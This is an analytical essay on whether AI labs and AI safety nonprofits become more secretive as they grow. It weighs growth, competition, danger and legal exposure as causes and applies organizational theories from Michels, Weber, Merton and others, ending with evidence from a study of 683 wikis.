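# Do AI Labs and AI Safety Nonprofits Become More Secretive as They Grow?

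## What would count as a drift to secrecy

The organizations that build and study advanced artificial intelligence range from companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to small charities that test those models or fund research on their dangers. Many of them began by promising to share their work. Technology companies are often secretive, but AI was an exception in the 2010s because companies recruited academics partly by letting them continue to publish, according to the news outlet Semafor. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described most leading developers as highly open in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and noted that openness was part of OpenAI's brand. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Semafor reported, the top companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing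 papers.

People disagree about why AI labs have become more secretive. Organizations of any kind may become more secretive as they grow. Or the labs may have done so because rivals were copying them, because their models had become dangerous, or because they feared lawsuits. Evidence can help settle this only once it is clear what counts as greater secrecy.

### Five kinds of information

Transparency means making information available to people outside the organization, and secrecy means deliberately withholding information that outsiders want, whatever the motive. Neither term is much use without specifying which information and which outsiders. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people and found that 53% of those who build AI products thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of ordinary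 users.

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. For AI organizations five dimensions cover most of what outsiders ask for:

- *Research results*: papers, talks and posts that explain how a method works or what an experiment found.
- *Artefacts*: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which anyone who holds them can run), its code and its training data.
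- *Model documentation*: descriptions of a particular model, its uses and its test scores, usually in a document called a system card or model card.
- *Evidence about risk*: results of tests for dangerous abilities, records of incidents, and accounts of how well the safeguards worked.
- *Governance and finances*: who sits on the board, who can overrule whom, what the organization has committed itself to and where its money comes from.

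These kinds overlap (a system card usually contains some evidence about risk), and each can be divided further. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) summarizes a classification scheme called the Model Openness Framework, which has 17 components, with separate entries for training code, inference code, training data and evaluation results. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that R1 therefore falls in the framework's Class III, "Open Model". Different people need different components. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that rebuilding a model from scratch requires its training code and data, while the weights alone are enough to repurpose it.

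Evidence about risk needs its own entry because an organization can publish a conclusion while withholding the evidence for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' public safety claims are too high-level for anyone to verify or disprove. She asks companies to share the underlying results so that outside scientists can form their own view.

Different kinds of disclosure can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab called Heron has 40 staff, publishes every paper with its code, lets anyone download its weights, and tells the public almost nothing about its board or donors. Six years later it has 900 staff. It publishes a handful of papers and no weights, but it releases a long system card with each new model and posts its board's rules and audited accounts on its website. A critic who scores each kind of disclosure from 0 to 10 might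 give the early Heron 9 for research results, 9 for artefacts, 3 for documentation, 1 for risk evidence and 1 for governance, a total of 23. The later Heron might get 3, 1, 8, 6 and 7, a total of 25. Its total score has risen slightly, even though a researcher who wants to build on its methods now has far less to work with.

Ordinary companies make this kind of trade. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that firms that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and voluntarily disclosed more non-proprietary information, but their overall transparency fell.

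### Drift

Drift is a lasting fall in an organization's transparency compared with its own earlier practice. Temporary delays do not count, so OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, with a smaller version first and the full one later, would not qualify by itself. The comparison is with the organization's own past because no organization is completely open. Bostrom observed that complete openness would mean something like permanent webcams and microphones in the lab. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026) discusses a proposed arms-control deal that comes close to this, under which everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see.

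An organization can be secretive without having drifted. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, and his colleagues examined all 317 AI companies that were privately held and worth over a billion dollars at some time between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article on the study, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, that more than half had never taken a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their models, so it overstates how little they disclose. But a company that never published has no earlier openness to lose. When many such companies enter the field, average openness drops even though no organization has changed.

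Field-wide averages can also mislead in the other direction. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The yearly number of papers rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, and the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. AI research as a whole became more open by this measure while the best-known labs were becoming more secretive. Both can happen at once because a lab that stops submitting papers drops out of the sample. Some of this may have occurred, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has declined by 14% since 2020. Detecting drift therefore requires following the same organizations from year to year.

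Even then, a count of papers doesn't account for the lab's size. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and in Ioannidis's data only eight of them had five or more qualifying papers. A lab that publishes twenty papers a year with 50 staff and still publishes twenty with 5,000 is probably publishing a far smaller share of its work. A fall in that share would be a drift to secrecy, but outsiders can't measure it because they can't see the unpublished work. They can instead check, for each new model, whether the developer has stopped disclosing something it disclosed for the last one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring university-led score of AI companies, allows roughly this kind of comparison.

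### Three readings of "predictably"

The strongest claim is that every organization becomes more secretive as it grows. It resembles the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which says that a small group of leaders always ends up controlling an organization, however democratic it was at first. In *Why Michels' 'iron law of oligarchy' is not an iron law* (2018), Diefenbach rejects that law. According to a summary by TSElosophers, a reading group in Turku, one of the objections is that no evidence could ever refute the law, because any organization that is still democratic might become oligarchic later. A law of secrecy has the same problem, since its defenders could say that a lab that has stayed open for twenty years just hasn't closed yet. The claim is testable only if it includes a deadline, such as "within ten years of founding" or "before it reaches 500 staff". One clear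 exception would then disprove it.

A weaker claim is that most organizations become more secretive as they grow. A few exceptions wouldn't refute this, but a biased sample would distort the estimate. OpenAI gets so much attention partly because it changed, and anyone who collects famous cases of labs that changed will find a rate near 100%. A fair estimate needs a list chosen without regard to how the organizations turned out, such as all the AI labs and safety nonprofits founded in a given period, including those that stayed obscure.

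The remaining possibility is that organizations with certain features become more secretive and others mostly don't. The features might be selling access to a model, depending on outside investors, or having no legal duty to disclose. This reading is the most useful for anyone designing an organization, because it implies that the design can affect secrecy. TSElosophers thought that Diefenbach had in effect diluted the iron law into an "iron threat", a pressure that an organization has to keep resisting. This reading is also the easiest to abuse, because there are perhaps a dozen prominent labs and at least as many features to choose from, so some combination will always fit the past. A conditional claim is credible when its proponents name the features first and it then holds for organizations that nobody used to construct it.

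### The rival explanations

If growth and age cause secrecy, any organization should become more secretive as it grows, including a charity with nothing to sell. It should withhold even information that would not help competitors or terrorists, such as board minutes, and it should not become more open again while it keeps growing. Michels and later sociologists proposed several mechanisms, including the tendency of organizations in one field to become alike. The measure of growth also matters. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports from PitchBook data that headcounts at start-ups worth over a billion dollars are shrinking, so a company's revenue may grow very fast while its staff hardly grows. If layers of management cause secrecy, such a company should stay fairly open.

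Competition can make a lab secretive because rivals can copy what it publishes. Bostrom listed reasons a firm might publish anyway: its researchers stay able to absorb other people's work, it keeps a head start while others catch up, and it attracts talented people who want a public reputation. Those benefits have to outweigh what rivals gain. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that firms produce more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when rivals use it. The standard cautionary example in AI is Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of it, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla said in the Chinese report on Ioannidis's study that nobody paid Google for it. If competition is what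 makes labs secretive, they should hide know-how but not other information.

Know-how is hard to separate from the rest, though. According to a Reuters investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worried about trade secrets (relayed in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The worry has some basis, since Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle problems such as monitoring. A risk report detailed enough for outsiders to check may also let rivals copy the company's methods.

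A lab that withholds information because it is dangerous should show a different pattern. It should withhold what is hazardous to spread, such as a working method for removing a model's safeguards, and little more. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, and worried mainly about openness in source code, science and perhaps capabilities. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on deliberate misuse, proposed that researchers might share some results only with vetted people, and asked that any rethinking of openness be transparent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warned that outsiders need some view of the projects inside labs to hold the labs accountable. So a lab whose real motive is danger should be willing to publish its rules for withholding and to show the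 withheld material to somebody.

Legal exposure is a narrower explanation for secrecy. A company that trained its model on copyrighted books has a good reason not to list them; Anthropic settled a lawsuit over such books for $1.5 billion. If legal exposure is the cause, companies should stay silent about the sources of their training data and be cautious with any internal document that a plaintiff might quote. They should also disclose less once lawsuits begin, and the effect should be weaker for a developer that licensed all its data.

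Applied to the five kinds of information, the explanations come apart like this:

| | Growth and age | Competition | Danger | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research results | Fewer of all sorts | Fewer on methods rivals could copy | Only hazardous findings withheld | Little change |
| Artefacts | Fewer of all sorts | Weights, code and data withheld | Weights of the most capable models withheld | Training data withheld; weights can stay public |
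| Model documentation | Vaguer throughout | Silent on design and computing power | Full, minus hazardous details | Silent on data sources |
| Evidence about risk | Vaguer throughout | Withheld where it reveals methods | Conclusions public, recipes withheld | Incident records and internal messages withheld |
| Governance and finances | Vaguer throughout | Mostly public | Public | Public, apart from internal documents |

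### Everything changed at once

Comparing an AI lab before and after it grew can't show whether growth made it more secretive, because the field also grew, became commercial and became more dangerous in the same years. Two accounts of OpenAI's secrecy fit the dates, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) describes both. OpenAI said that its larger models might be powerful enough to do harm, while other observers noted that the secrecy arrived together with models that were worth money.

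Shorter intervals don't help much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists what changed in the year or so before its scoring: new companies entered, OpenAI changed its corporate status, copyright suits advanced, investment in data centres reached unprecedented levels, and several developers said they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to a level acceptable for release. If staff, revenue, danger and lawsuits all rise every year while publication falls, each of the four correlates with the fall about equally well, and adding more labs from the same years does little to separate their effects.

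The causes also reinforce one another. A successful product pays for staff and computing power, which make a more capable model possible, and a more capable model is more dangerous and a better target for a lawsuit. Growth might therefore underlie all the other causes. Researchers can test only the narrower question of whether growth makes an organization more secretive when its rivals, hazards and lawsuits stay much the same.

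Labs' own explanations for secrecy are limited evidence of their motives. Smith and colleagues list competitive advantage, intellectual property and copyright exposure among the reasons companies may have for withholding information, and add that developers may claim safety as a reason. Safety is the most flattering of these, so a lab would have cause to cite it whether or not it was decisive. But safety is not merely a pretext. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. That is a serious reason to keep weights private, but it doesn't justify concealing which books went into the training data.

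Better evidence would come from organizations where growth and market competition don't occur together. A safety nonprofit that lives on grants may grow tenfold without ever selling a model. If it still becomes more secretive, about its governance as well as its research, that would suggest growth is the cause. But nonprofits also compete for donors and staff, and an evaluator may disclose less because the labs it tests demand confidentiality. If a small company in a fiercely competitive market stops publishing its methods while its headcount stays the same, growth can't be the explanation.

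Sudden outside changes can also isolate the effect of competition. US state courts adopted, at different times, a doctrine that lets a company stop a former employee from taking a job with a rival if the employee would inevitably use the company's trade secrets there. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, treated each adoption as a sudden change in how much a firm loses by disclosing information. Firms responded by revealing less about who their customers were, especially in industries where new competitors threatened to enter. Because a court ruling doesn't immediately make a firm older or larger, this design separates competition from growth in a way that no history of a single lab can. Nobody has an equally clean test for AI labs, though a copyright ruling that affected only some developers would come close.

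Where no such event exists, the best clue is exactly what an organization withheld and from whom. Keeping a dangerous test result from the public but showing it to vetted outside researchers fits the danger explanation. If a lab refuses those researchers too, and won't say how much computing power it used, competition is the likelier motive.

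## Theories of why growing organizations close up

Sociologists have argued for more than a century that organizations change character as they grow. Most of them wrote about power, rules or management and said little about what organizations disclose to outsiders. Applying their theories to AI labs and safety nonprofits therefore means inferring how the internal changes they describe would affect disclosure. Some of the theories allow for growth to make an organization either more or less transparent.

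### From open accounts to summary reports

The iron law of oligarchy is the best known of these theories. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels based it on the history of socialist parties and trade unions, which campaigned for democratic government. Some of these organizations at first hid almost nothing from their members. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and written authorization signed by every member to negotiate wages. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time. This kept mistrust from spreading and taught members enough bookkeeping that any of them could take over the leadership.

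Growth undermines this arrangement. Ten thousand people can't gather for every decision, so they have to delegate. The first delegates are interchangeable, and many early English unions picked theirs by rotation or by lot. As the work becomes more complicated, delegates need legal knowledge and a talent for speaking, so the organization starts to train them. German socialists opened a party school in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour.

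Trained officials are hard to replace, because everyone else is busy earning a living. Michels considered this the leaders' main source of power, and he noted that they often reminded members of it by offering to resign. Ferdinand Lassalle, president of the General Association of German Workers, offered to resign in 1864 when a member named Vahlteich proposed changing the rules, and the association expelled Vahlteich.

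According to Michels, party members learn less and less as their party grows, without any particular change in the rules. They "must content themselves with summary reports" and an occasional committee of inquiry, while party congresses send the important questions to committees that meet in private. It is hard to call this secrecy, since nobody has yet tried to withhold anything. A lab can become less transparent in the same way. The head of a 40-person lab can show a visitor nearly everything, but the head of a 4,000-person lab has to summarize, and a summary leaves things out even when nobody has a motive to hide them.

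The motive for closing up comes later, when leaders have posts to defend. They worry most about rivals who might replace them, so they try to control what dissenting colleagues say. Party leaders pressed dissenters to give up independent journals and write for the party's official publications, and the German party forbade its members to contribute to the capitalist press. Members of parliament also learned to obscure simple matters with technical language that ordinary party members could not follow.

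For an AI lab, this argument implies that deliberate secrecy should start with governance and internal dissent, such as who disagreed with a decision, how the leaders got their posts, and what the board heard before it voted. A paper on training methods seldom threatens anyone's job, so under this theory leaders have little reason to suppress it. The theory therefore doesn't explain the fall in published research well, though that is the change outsiders noticed most.

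Michels also thought leaders had more limited authority over well-to-do followers than over poor ones, and he hoped education would make members better at supervising the people they had elected. AI researchers are highly educated and well paid, which should make it difficult for leaders to keep them uninformed. But that helps the public only if the researchers are free to share what they know.

C. W. Cassinelli (1953), in *The Law of Oligarchy*, found the general idea plausible but Michels's statement of it "badly confused and quite incomplete". Michels never defined oligarchy, and Cassinelli counted five meanings of the word in Michels's book. He objected most that Michels shifted without notice from meaning leaders whom the members do not control to meaning leaders who exploit the members. This distinction matters for transparency because thin reporting alone is evidence only of weak control.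 Leaders who escape control may report little simply because nobody makes them report more, whereas leaders who exploit the members have something specific to hide, such as pay or private deals.

### Labs never had voting members

A larger obstacle to applying the law to AI organizations is that it concerns organizations whose members are supposed to rule. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* describes his starting hypothesis as being about organizations "committed to the realization of democratic values". *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) likewise presents the law as a theory of membership organizations before testing it on 683 wikis. Another well-known test concerned a printers' union whose members elected their officers.

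AI labs have no voting members, and their founders, directors and investors have made the decisions from the start. Most safety nonprofits have no voting members either, and their boards usually choose their own successors. Because a few people have always run these organizations, rule by a few cannot by itself explain why a lab published freely in one year and stopped a few years later.

Parts of the theory still apply despite this objection. A large staff makes summary reporting necessary whether or not anyone votes. Shaw and Hill also divide the law into a structural part, in which a small group of professionals monopolizes authority, and a part about goals, in which those professionals become interested in preserving the organization for its own sake. A lab can start with authority already concentrated and still undergo the change in goals, because its leaders have far more to lose when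 the company is worth billions than when it was small. But these explanations rest on scale or changed incentives, not on oligarchization, the passing of control from members to leaders.

Drift may even be easier without members. An Italian farm worker had a right to see the league's books, so leaders who wanted to close them had to get around that right. A lab's leaders chose to publish its early papers and could stop without overruling anybody, because readers had no right to the next one.

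### Secrets kept for power

The German sociologist Max Weber, who taught Michels, wrote directly about secrecy in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his *Economy and Society*. He defined bureaucracy as administration by trained, salaried officials who follow rules and keep files, and he counted large capitalist companies among the purest examples. He argued that whoever officially commands these officials, whether an electorate, a parliament or a king, is an amateur facing experts, and that the officials widen this gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret.

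He accepted that some of this secrecy is necessary, because companies have competitors, states may have enemies, and armies and diplomats cannot work entirely in public. But he thought officials extended secrecy far beyond those areas out of an interest in power. They fight a parliament's attempts to investigate them because an ill-informed parliament is weak, and they defend the "office secret" fanatically even where they can give no practical reason for it.

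Secrecy is more likely to be for protection than for power if the withheld information would have helped a rival or an enemy, but the two can overlap. Weber observed that any fighting posture towards outsiders tends to strengthen whoever holds power inside. Managers may write confidentiality rules to keep methods from competitors, then find the same rules useful for withholding information from their own board.

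*Official Secrets*, by the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006), quotes a passage in which Weber distinguishes officials' technical expertise from the knowledge of facts and documents they acquire by doing the job. A researcher who changes employer can take technical expertise along, but knowledge from the files is much harder for outsiders to obtain. In an AI lab, the files would hold incident logs, failed safety tests and a manager's reasons for going ahead with a release. Weber's argument implies that secrecy would exceed practical need most clearly in evidence about risk and in governance. *Weber* (Harper's, 2009) applies the same reasoning to Germany around the First World War, where officials more often than not invoked secrecy to hide facts showing that they had acted foolishly, corruptly or even criminally.

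Weber attributed secrecy to a permanent expert staff that keeps its own records and answers to people who know less. A foundation with fifteen professional employees and a part-time board could fit that description better than a volunteer network of thousands, so these theories don't establish that secrecy always rises with headcount. Weber also rejected the core of Michels's case, that indispensability brings power, pointing out that slave economies could not do without their slaves either. He left open whether bureaucracies were gaining power in modern states. He did think companies had an advantage over governments, because a secret is safer in a firm's books than in a public authority's files.

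Weber's discussion of kings suggests a possible remedy. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber argued that a constitutional king could often do better than an absolute one, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him. A board that can't judge its own technical staff is in a similar position, so it has a selfish reason to let outside critics see the evidence. If boards push for disclosure while managers resist it, that would be good evidence for Weber's theory. If both agree on silence, the gap in knowledge between them can't be the whole explanation.

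### When rules and allies replace the goal

Goal displacement usually means that an organization's survival replaces its original aim. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1957) used the term more narrowly, to mean that rules become ends in themselves. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave reliably, so it teaches them devotion to the rules and rewards it with promotion and a pension. Staff come to treat the rules as absolute and apply them even in cases the rule-makers never imagined, where the habits that usually make the organization efficient cause it to fail.

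His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that the Antarctic expedition had taken him out of the country, although it was an American expedition and he had travelled on a ship under the American flag.

The theory of goal displacement implies that an organization's existing practices will harden, whether they favor secrecy or openness. Suppose a lab starts reviewing its papers because a few might help someone build a weapon. The reviewers' careers depend on having followed the procedure, so they keep applying it in full to harmless papers, and publication slows down. But if a lab requires a system card for every model it releases, staff who have learned to respect that rule may keep producing the cards long after the leadership has lost interest.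 They may also fill in the template without asking whether a reader can learn anything from it.

Merton, following Weber, wrote that bureaucracies may discuss their policies in public but almost completely avoid discussing their techniques. Companies guard cost figures, client lists, new processes and production plans. A lab that publishes its principles at length but none of its methods fits this description well, though so would any business with competitors. Merton's description can't show that growth made the lab secretive.

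He also described two ways resentful officials could handle a newly elected superior. They could withhold detailed information and let him make mistakes, or bring him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. A very long system card might overwhelm the public in the same way, even if the lab meant to be helpful, so page counts are a poor measure of transparency.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes something closer to the usual sense of goal displacement, because the organization compromised its goals to survive. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, and they turned much of its farm programme over to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organization dominated by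 better-off farmers. These allies protected the agency politically. In return, the agency came to support them against other federal programmes and weakened its own policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organization absorbs outsiders into its decision-making to head off a threat. In formal co-optation, the organization gives people a visible seat but little power. In informal co-optation, it gives a strong group real influence and keeps quiet about it, because an agency that claims to serve everyone can't easily admit that it has favourites. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early history, puts more weight on political conflict and outright domination, so Selznick's reading of the case is open to dispute.

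Selznick's distinction is still useful for AI organizations, especially nonprofits. A safety nonprofit might depend on one donor for most of its budget, or on one lab for access to the models it tests. If Selznick was right, it will probably become less open about what those backers can veto, while advertising any advisory council that has no real authority. This has little to do with size, and a very small charity with a single funder could be the most affected.

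### Stages of growth

Life-cycle models make the link to growth more explicit. Henry Mintzberg (1984), in *Power and the life cycles of organizations*, describes theories of this type as proposing common sequences of forms through which organizations pass as they survive and develop. The best-known version is by the management scholar Larry Greiner (1972), in *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow*, who described five phases. A quiet period of growth in each ends in a crisis that the next phase has to solve:

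- *Creativity*: the founders care about the product and dislike management, and staff talk often and informally. The company outgrows this and needs a capable manager.
- *Direction*: the new manager introduces budgets, specialized jobs and a hierarchy, and communication becomes formal. Lower-level staff start to feel stifled.
- *Delegation*: local managers run their own units, and headquarters intervenes mainly on the basis of periodic reports. Top executives begin to feel that they have lost control.
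- *Coordination*: headquarters hires many staff to plan and review what the units do. Procedures multiply until they get in the way of solving problems.
- *Collaboration*: teams drawn from several departments replace much of the formal control, and the company cuts or reassigns its headquarters experts.

This scheme doesn't deal with outsiders or mention lawyers or communications staff, but it is fairly easy to guess where they would fit. Formal approval would fit in the direction phase, when jobs become specialized and a hierarchy appears. A legal or communications department that can hold back a paper resembles the headquarters reviewers of the coordination phase, who make line managers justify their actions to what Greiner called a "watchdog audience".

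Adding reviewers can reduce publication even if none of them wants secrecy. Take Heron, the imaginary lab that grew from 40 staff to 900. In the early days, one founder reads each paper and approves 90% of them. Later, each paper needs separate approval from research management, security, legal and communications. If each of the four also approves 90%, independently of the others, about 66% of papers get through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each takes two weeks and they work in turn, review delays an approved paper by eight weeks. Incentives probably reduce publication further, since reviewers get blamed for letting a damaging paper through but rarely hear about it when they stop a useful one.

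The model also bears on whether outside pressure or internal development drives change. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that market opportunities determine a company's strategy and that strategy determines its structure. Greiner stressed the reverse, that structure influences strategy, and thought that a company's future may depend less on outside forces than on its own history. If that is right, a lab should become more bureaucratic, and so slower to publish, even when the market puts little pressure on it. But Greiner also thought that companies in fast-growing industries pass through the phases sooner because they have to hire quickly. This makes the effects of growth and competition hard to separate in a fast-growing industry like AI.

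Age alone has less effect than growth. Greiner noted that organizations that do not grow can keep many of the same practices for long periods. A nonprofit that has stayed at 20 people for fifteen years should therefore be about as open as it was at the start, unless something other than its own development has changed that.

Robert Quinn and Kim Cameron combined nine earlier models in a 1983 article, *Organizational Life Cycles and Shifting Criteria of Effectiveness*. Their four stages are entrepreneurial activity, a close-knit collective, formalization and control, and elaboration of structure, in which the organization decentralizes and adapts to its surroundings again. They argued that the standard of success changes with each stage. A young organization needs resources and outside support, while a formalized one values stability, control and productivity. Publishing is one way for a new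 lab to win support from people who have never heard of it. Once the lab can attract customers and investors without publishing, a paper brings in less support but still has to pass through the lab's controls.

Both models imply that a lab's transparency should fall in the middle of its growth and then partly recover. Companies simplify their controls in Greiner's collaboration phase and turn outward again in Quinn and Cameron's last stage. Few would claim that any large AI lab has gone through all the stages.

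The evidence for these models only weakly supports a forecast. Greiner relied mostly on case studies of companies, and Quinn and Cameron illustrated their scheme with a single state agency. In a commentary added in 1998, Greiner wrote that the phases overlap, that each can last from 3 to 15 years, and that few organizations go through all of them because most fail early or are bought by a larger company. Phases that vary this much in length can be fitted to almost any organization's history.

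### Why organizations in one field become alike

In their 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in an established field resemble each other so much. They defined a field as everyone in a recognized area of activity, including suppliers, customers and regulators as well as rivals. They argued that the process of becoming alike, which they called isomorphism, has three sources and can happen without making the organizations more efficient.

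*Coercive* isomorphism comes from pressure by organizations that others depend on. A government can require a report, and a large customer can demand a security audit before it signs a contract. DiMaggio and Powell proposed that the more an organization depends on another, the more it will come to resemble that other organization. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to test its models may adopt the lab's confidentiality rules.

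*Mimetic* isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When managers don't know what works, or their goals are vague, they copy an organization that looks successful. "Make sure advanced AI benefits everyone" is a very vague goal. If the most admired lab stops describing its training methods and loses nothing by it, newcomers may copy its secrecy along with its other practices. OpenAI appealed to "industry standards" when explaining its own disclosure, which shows how a common practice can become a justification.

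*Normative* isomorphism comes from professions. People who trained in the same departments and belong to the same networks bring similar ideas of proper conduct to every employer. The academics whom AI companies recruited in the 2010s expected to publish, which helped keep the companies open. Product managers, security specialists and corporate lawyers learn other habits. As a lab hires more of them, its norms should change even if every researcher still wants to publish.

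All three can raise transparency when the field treats disclosure as normal. System cards are an example. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed short standardized "model cards" to record what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic and Google also publish documents of this kind. Imitation can spread the format because a new developer can copy it instead of working out what to disclose. Safety researchers who change employers bring the expectation with them, and governments can require such documents. A company that had never documented its models might therefore disclose more as it grew, because publishing a card is standard in its field.

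The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt the structures others expect of them while their daily work goes on much as before. Two system cards can likewise have the same headings even if one reports failed tests in detail and the other has only a paragraph of reassurance. Finding out whether a norm has raised transparency therefore requires comparing what the documents disclose.

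Isomorphism also differs from the other theories in predicting that labs will become more alike, whether or not they grow. If three labs that disclose 80, 50 and 20 of 100 items all converge on 30, two become more secretive and the third becomes more open. A ten-person company founded after the convergence might disclose 30 items from its first day. Evidence for isomorphism would therefore include a narrowing range of disclosure among labs, and new labs that start near the current norm whatever their size.

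### What would count against each theory

Only the life-cycle models and Michels's account of delegation treat size as a direct cause. The other theories rely on causes that often accompany growth, such as a professional staff or dependence on powerful backers, but these causes could also operate in an organization that never grows. For each theory, the table gives an observation that would count against it.

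| Theory | Cause | Predicted direction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligarchy | Size forces delegation to experts, who later defend their posts | Down: vaguer reports, then deliberate secrecy about governance and dissent | A lab multiplies its staff and still publishes full accounts and internal disagreements |
| Official secrecy | Expert staff with their own records answer to people who know less | Down, further than rivals or enemies can justify | Managers volunteer embarrassing records that nobody could force them to release |
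| Goal displacement through rules | Staff treat procedures as ends in themselves | Existing practice hardens, whether open or closed | Staff readily drop a publication rule once the reason for it has gone |
| Goal displacement through co-optation | The organization trades influence for support | Down on its terms with backers | It publishes its agreements with the backers it depends on most |
| Life cycle | Growth adds formal control and reviewers | Down in the middle stages, partly up later | Publication falls while approval is still informal, or stays low after controls loosen |
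| Isomorphism | Dependence, imitation and shared professional training | Towards the field's norm, up or down | Labs with the same regulators, customers and hiring pool grow further apart |

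## Tests of the theories outside AI

Researchers have tested parts of these theories on wikis, trade unions, hospitals, charities and university scientists. Hardly any studies measured secrecy in the same organizations as they grew, so each answers only part of the question. Overall, the results support competition more than growth as a cause of secrecy.

### Power on 683 public wikis

The largest test of Michels's law is Shaw and Hill's study of wikis, websites that their readers write and edit. These were volunteer projects hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects such as video games, television shows and the academic job market. Shaw and Hill started with the complete editing history of 76,473 wikis up to April 2010. Most had only a handful of contributors, so they kept the 1% with the most. Discarding wikis with corrupted data left 683. The median wiki in this group had 218 contributors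 and seven administrators, who can delete pages and block other users.

For every week of each wiki's life, Shaw and Hill recorded three things:

- whether the wiki appointed a new administrator;
- how many edits administrators made to the pages where the community discusses and sets its rules;
- how many edits by experienced contributors the administrators reversed.

Reversals matter because they suggest that leaders and members want different things. To keep vandalism and spam out of the count, Shaw and Hill included only contributors with at least five edits that stood and no more than a quarter of their edits reversed.

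They then used regression models to relate each measure to the number of accounts that had ever edited the wiki, holding constant the wiki's age, number of pages and administrators, and how busy it was that week. All three measures moved in the direction Michels predicted. When the number of accounts doubles, the odds that a wiki appoints a new administrator in a given week fall by about 14%. Administrators' edits to the rule pages rise by about 2%, and their reversals of experienced contributors' edits by about 3%.

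The coefficients are 0.025 and 0.045, and because the models use logarithms of both accounts and edits, 1% more accounts goes with only 0.025% more rule-page edits and 0.045% more reversals. The paper describes these as increases of 3% and 5%, which seems to be a mistake. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that for a typical wiki the two effects each amount to a fraction of an edit per week, and that members might not feel them as a shift to oligarchy. Their result on appointments is more substantial. Wikis can appoint as many administrators as they like for free, yet the small group that was there at the beginning mostly kept the posts to itself. Age also had its own effect, since older wikis tended to appoint fewer administrators than younger ones of the same size.

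The study can't show whether growth leads to secrecy, because Wikia hosted only public wikis. Every edit, reversal and rule change stayed on the public record as wikis grew and power became more concentrated. Oligarchization therefore doesn't have to bring secrecy, at least where leaders can't hide the records. Nobody knows what these administrators would have done if they could have made the rule pages private. They may also have settled some matters by email or in private chats, which the data does not cover.

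Wikipedia was not in the sample, and people who studied it closely came to less gloomy conclusions. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced changes between August 2003 and the end of 2006 in an important policy on whether readers can verify what an article says. He found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. An administrator who threatens other editors is likely to face a review on a public noticeboard. Anyone unhappy with the leadership can also copy the encyclopedia and its software to start a competing project, called a fork. Wikipedia's list of forks had more than a hundred entries, although none came close to the original in size or popularity. *Wikipedia: A self-organizing bureaucracy*, which draws on 118 conversations and interviews and also covers the foundation that runs the site, describes alternating periods in which power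 became more concentrated and then spread out again.

One policy on one website is weak evidence against a pattern in 683 wikis, but forking shows how openness can restrain leaders. Outsiders can threaten to leave and take the work with them only because all of it is already public under a licence that permits copying. Developers who release a model's weights under such a licence give outsiders a similar power over that model. But the release doesn't cover the next model, and old models lose their value much faster than old encyclopedias.

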